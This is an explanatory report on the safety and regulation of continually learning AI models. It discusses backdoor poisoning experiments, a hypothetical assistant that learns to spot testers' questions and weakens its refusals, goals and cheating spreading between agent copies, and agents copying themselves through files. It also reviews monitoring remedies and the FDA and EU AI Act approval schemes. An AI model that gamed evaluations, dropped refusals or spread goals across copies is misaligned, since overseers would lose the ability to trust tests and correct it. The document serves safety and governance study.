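Harmless data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on poisoned examples that had little effect by themselves. When they added clean examples of a similar kind, the models learned a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In one harmless test, a model trained on the poisoned examples alone never answered in German. A model trained on the same examples mixed with clean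 ones answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present, and never otherwise. A similar experiment with misaligned answers had a smaller effect, raising their rate under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

They attribute this to the contrast that clean examples provide. If every example contains the trigger, little in the training data ties the behavior to it, but clean examples without the trigger reveal the difference. Unrelated data had a much weaker effect or none, so the result does not show that mixing in refusals would strengthen an attack. In a public service, however, ordinary users would supply plenty of similar clean data without anyone planning it.

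Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often this would happen in a real stream. Their result still means that an operator can't show a batch is safe by training a copy of the model on that batch alone. The test has to use the whole mixture, and it could still miss a backdoor whose trigger the operator doesn't know. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as tags and templates, before combining sources, but they have not tested this.

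## Proposals and rules for approving a system that keeps changing

Anchors, filters and repeated safety training can limit what an update does to a model, but someone still has to decide whether the changed model may stay in use. Cursor decides for itself by testing each new version of Composer before release. For medical devices and some other products, the law gives regulators a say, and their procedures are mostly designed for products that do not change after testing.

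### How a test result expires

An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if a model learns in use, its test results gradually become less reliable. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. In three tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

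The test results could be wrong within six months for several reasons. CodeBot may learn how to exploit vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Its refusals may weaken because users push back on them. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. In that case, repeating the tests would not reveal the change.

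The refusals weaken because the training signal measures user satisfaction but not harm. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal by saying that they are security professionals, and 990 of them are telling the truth. All 1,000 are satisfied if CodeBot gives in, and none are if it keeps refusing. Training on satisfaction therefore favors giving in to everyone, including the ten who lied, regardless of the harm those ten do.

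CodeBot is a thought experiment, but Khattar and colleagues' results support the general idea. Three of their five small models refused less after training on everyday instructions, although they learned from votes on their own answers rather than from users' objections.

When a model keeps changing, published descriptions of it also become outdated, and it is unclear when it counts as a new version. After an accident, investigators may be unable to tell whether the original training or later learning caused it. In January 2026, the Oxford essay described continual learning at scale as still far off for the most advanced models. Two months later, Cursor announced that it was retraining Composer on users' reactions, though Composer is a specialized coding model.

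### Four proposed remedies

The Oxford essay proposes limits on drift, update logs, separating stable parts from changeable ones, and continuous certification, but it does not describe any of them as fully developed.

A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, with a new evaluation if it moved further. If the distance is averaged over ordinary traffic, it could hide a large change in how the model handles rare harmful requests. Suppose a regulator uses the average KL divergence between the two versions' outputs, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. If the chance of refusing a harmful request fell from 90% to 10%, the divergence on those requests would be 1.76, but this would add only 0.00018 to the average. If the chance of some routine answer to the other requests fell from 90% to 88%, the average would rise by about 0.002, roughly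 eleven times as much. The regulator would therefore need a separate bound for harmful requests.

Update logs would record what a model learned after release, so that investigators could trace a fault to its source. Reading the log might not be enough, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiments a backdoor came from the combination of poisoned and clean examples. An investigator might have to repeat the training with and without the suspect data.

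The third remedy would store safety behavior in parts of the model that don't change and let other parts learn. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan suggests something similar, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web. Basic beliefs, such as the rules of logic, sit at the center and rarely change, while experience revises those at the edge. Chan asks whether engineers could give neural networks a protected core like this, and how they could make sure it held the right values. SafeAnchor's unprotected baseline showed that freezing most of a network does not by itself create such a core.

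Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behavior in real time instead of approving it once. They would need ongoing access to its weights and training data, and tests that the model could not learn to pass without being safe.

The Oxford essay expresses hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could eventually make such monitoring less demanding. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, an operator could check them after every batch of updates. But current methods describe a model that stays fixed. A refusal mechanism can also survive without controlling the answer, as it did in Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned model, so checking only whether the mechanism is still present could miss the problem.

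### The cost of testing without pause

Before a major release, developers use reinforcement learning to align the model, run benchmark tests, and have people try to provoke harmful behavior. They publish the test results in a document called a model card. Chan points out that these methods assume a single static model and cost too much to repeat continually.

In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. SafeAnchor's refusal test took about five minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, each company would need five machines running constantly to test every update, and each result would arrive five updates late. The test used only 200 harmful requests, far fewer than a full evaluation would need.

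Chan suggests some checks that take less compute. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers. Probes can perform about as well as a separate language model with a fraction of the compute. However, developers train a probe on one version of a model, so later updates could make the probe unreliable.

Another method is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. For a language model, the tester might compare its responses to the same harmful request in English and in French. A model that fulfilled both requests would pass, so the method can detect a model that refuses inconsistently but not one that has stopped refusing entirely. Chan says that researchers have not yet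 applied these checks to continual learning and that the checks are unlikely to be sufficient.

Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. If the test results influence training, even indirectly, the model may improve on them without becoming safer in general.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers now do safety training near the end of a model's development to correct bad habits from earlier stages. If the model keeps learning after deployment, later training can undo the correction, and the model's values might change.

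The simplest way a model's alignment could change after release is through the tasks it performs. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good behavior, but after release, customers choose the tasks. People paid for billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and a model that learned from the same incentive might too.

An agent might also change its goals by reasoning about them. If two instructions conflict, it might look for a simpler principle behind both and apply that principle elsewhere. People sometimes do this when they move from everyday moral rules to a theory such as utilitarianism, with results that others may find admirable or appalling. In an ordinary chat, a model's conclusions disappear when the session ends, but an agent with lasting memory can save them. How often this would happen is uncertain, because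 agents may mostly reflect on how to achieve their goals and not on the goals themselves. Liang and colleagues saw a modest version of this kind of change when agents turned permission for one chore into a standing rule.

Changes could spread between copies of a model through shared memories or weight updates. A goal that involved gaining influence would be especially likely to spread, because an agent with that goal would have a reason to pass it on. Vaid saw cheating spread through a shared record, but it was a habit on one kind of task, not a long-term goal.

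Continual learning also weakens two precautions developers take before release. They can remove dangerous information from the training data, but a model that learns in use might pick it up later. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which would be harder to screen than a complete dataset. Developers can also test a model in thousands of simulated situations, but they can't easily simulate the months of connected memories an agent builds up while working.

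### Bounded and readable updates

These risks are less serious when a system's learning is bounded and readable. Learning is bounded if it can't take the system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It is readable if a person can see what the system learned, and opaque otherwise. Both are matters of degree. An agent with fixed weights and a short file of notes is bounded and readable. A model that trains on each prompt and then resets is bounded but opaque, and one that keeps training all of its weights is usually neither bounded nor readable. Opaque learning that many copies share is especially risky, because a fault can spread before anyone sees it.

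Neither resets nor readable notes guarantee safety. Some of Antonelli and colleagues' models became less safe despite resets, as did some of Liang and colleagues' agents despite readable notes. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent that stored everything it had learned in files could reproduce itself elsewhere without anyone stealing its weights.

An operator can inspect and reverse bounded, readable learning, which is its main advantage. The main doubt is whether it is powerful enough. Difficult research may require changes to the weights, and if systems with unbounded learning turn out to be much more capable, competition will push companies to release them.

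One proposal for systems that change their weights is to repeat character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of traits and values. A developer could do a small amount of this training before each daily release, so that safety training would again come last. Repeated safety training has worked fairly well in short experiments, but it can leave problems that appear only with unusual prompts.

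Continual learning could also help with alignment. A developer could correct a model soon after it misbehaved, instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. If the model's memories were readable, monitors could examine them as well as its answers, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. But a method that teaches new skills well may not teach values well.

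### A plan approved with the device

US law already lets a manufacturer get approval for a medical device and for specific later changes at the same time. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the document that lists the changes a predetermined change control plan, and describes it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's 2025 edition, which is now in force, keeps the same three parts:

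- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It states whether software will make them automatically, whether every device will get the same change, and how often updates will happen.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the criteria for passing in advance.
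- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks.

If a planned change passes its tests, the manufacturer documents it and releases it without asking the FDA again. If the change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer must not release it under the plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer must file a new submission for a change that is not in the plan or can't meet the plan's methods or criteria. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA warns that departing from an approved plan would generally put a device in breach of US law, which could lead to its seizure.

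One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points. A retrained version detects 89% of emergencies in a test. If the test included 1,000 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.1% to 90.9%, and the version fails because its true sensitivity could be below the 88% limit. With 10,000 emergencies, the interval runs from about 88.4% to 89.6%, and the version passes.

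The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against a gradual decline. It also wants manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data, and asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

In another version of the example, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan has no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer therefore needs a new approval, even though the software is as good at its original task as before.

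The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, even continuously. It recognizes that these are more complex and suggests that manufacturers define limits on what automatic updates may change. None of its six hypothetical examples involves a device that retrains itself in use, so they offer little guidance on what limits would be acceptable.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

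The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which include some of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Three provisions matter most for systems that keep learning:

- **Substantial modification (Article 3).** This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
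- **Planned changes (Article 43).** A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.
- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** Providers must design learning systems to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might favor applicants from certain schools and then learn from the careers of the people it helped select. It would see few successful employees from other schools, and its bias could grow.

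Providers must also monitor their systems after release. A recital in the AI Act says this helps them deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready in time. Lewis Silkin advises companies to keep preparing, because the underlying duties have not changed.

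Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how hard it can be to identify a substantial modification. The paper is part of a series supported by several companies, including Apple and Microsoft. In one hypothetical case, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. These changes probably require a new assessment. It is less clear whether one is needed if the retailer only retrains the software on the past year's applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.

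A provider can reduce this uncertainty by describing a wide range of changes in the first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because the scope of that assessment affects who has to reassess the system later. But a broad description helps a regulator only if the provider has tested the changes it covers.

An approved change to one system can also cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider retrains its model as planned and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though its own model hasn't changed. If each provider tests only its own product, both could miss the problem.

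### Can a plan cover open-ended learning?

General-purpose AI systems fit this framework poorly. Schnurr notes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Responsibility is less clear when a general-purpose agent starts screening applicants as part of a broader task. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

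An FDA-style plan could probably cover part of what Composer does. It could allow retraining every five hours if each version passed private tests and refused almost as many harmful requests as the original. But it would have caught the drop in Composer's edits, or a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy, only if someone had thought to set a limit on it.

The problem is greater for a general model that learns whatever its users teach it. Its developer can't list the changes in advance, and new abilities like the unexpected one in the FDA's example would be routine. The criteria for passing are also harder to set. Intensive-care software has one main task, and a hospital can collect enough emergencies to measure how well the software does, but some of a general model's most serious failures are very rare. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could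 still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no failures, and the developer would need to repeat them after each update.

Automatic retraining adds another statistical problem. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time. If a system keeps producing unsafe versions and releases the first one that passes, the chance that it releases one within 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A plan would therefore need to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

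A more realistic plan for a general model would limit its behavior without trying to predict what it will learn. The plan could specify how much refusals may weaken compared with the original model, which tools and data the model may use, who can stop the updates, and when the approval expires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends that evaluators state how long their results remain valid. Such a plan could protect behavior that developers already know how to test, but it would do little to prevent new kinds of failure.

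The alternative is to let the model learn inside the company and release only frozen copies that evaluators have tested. The model could not adapt to users between releases, and they would wait longer for improvements, but the test results would apply to the model they were using. The risk would remain inside the company, where staff might rely on the changing version long before anyone outside had evaluated it.
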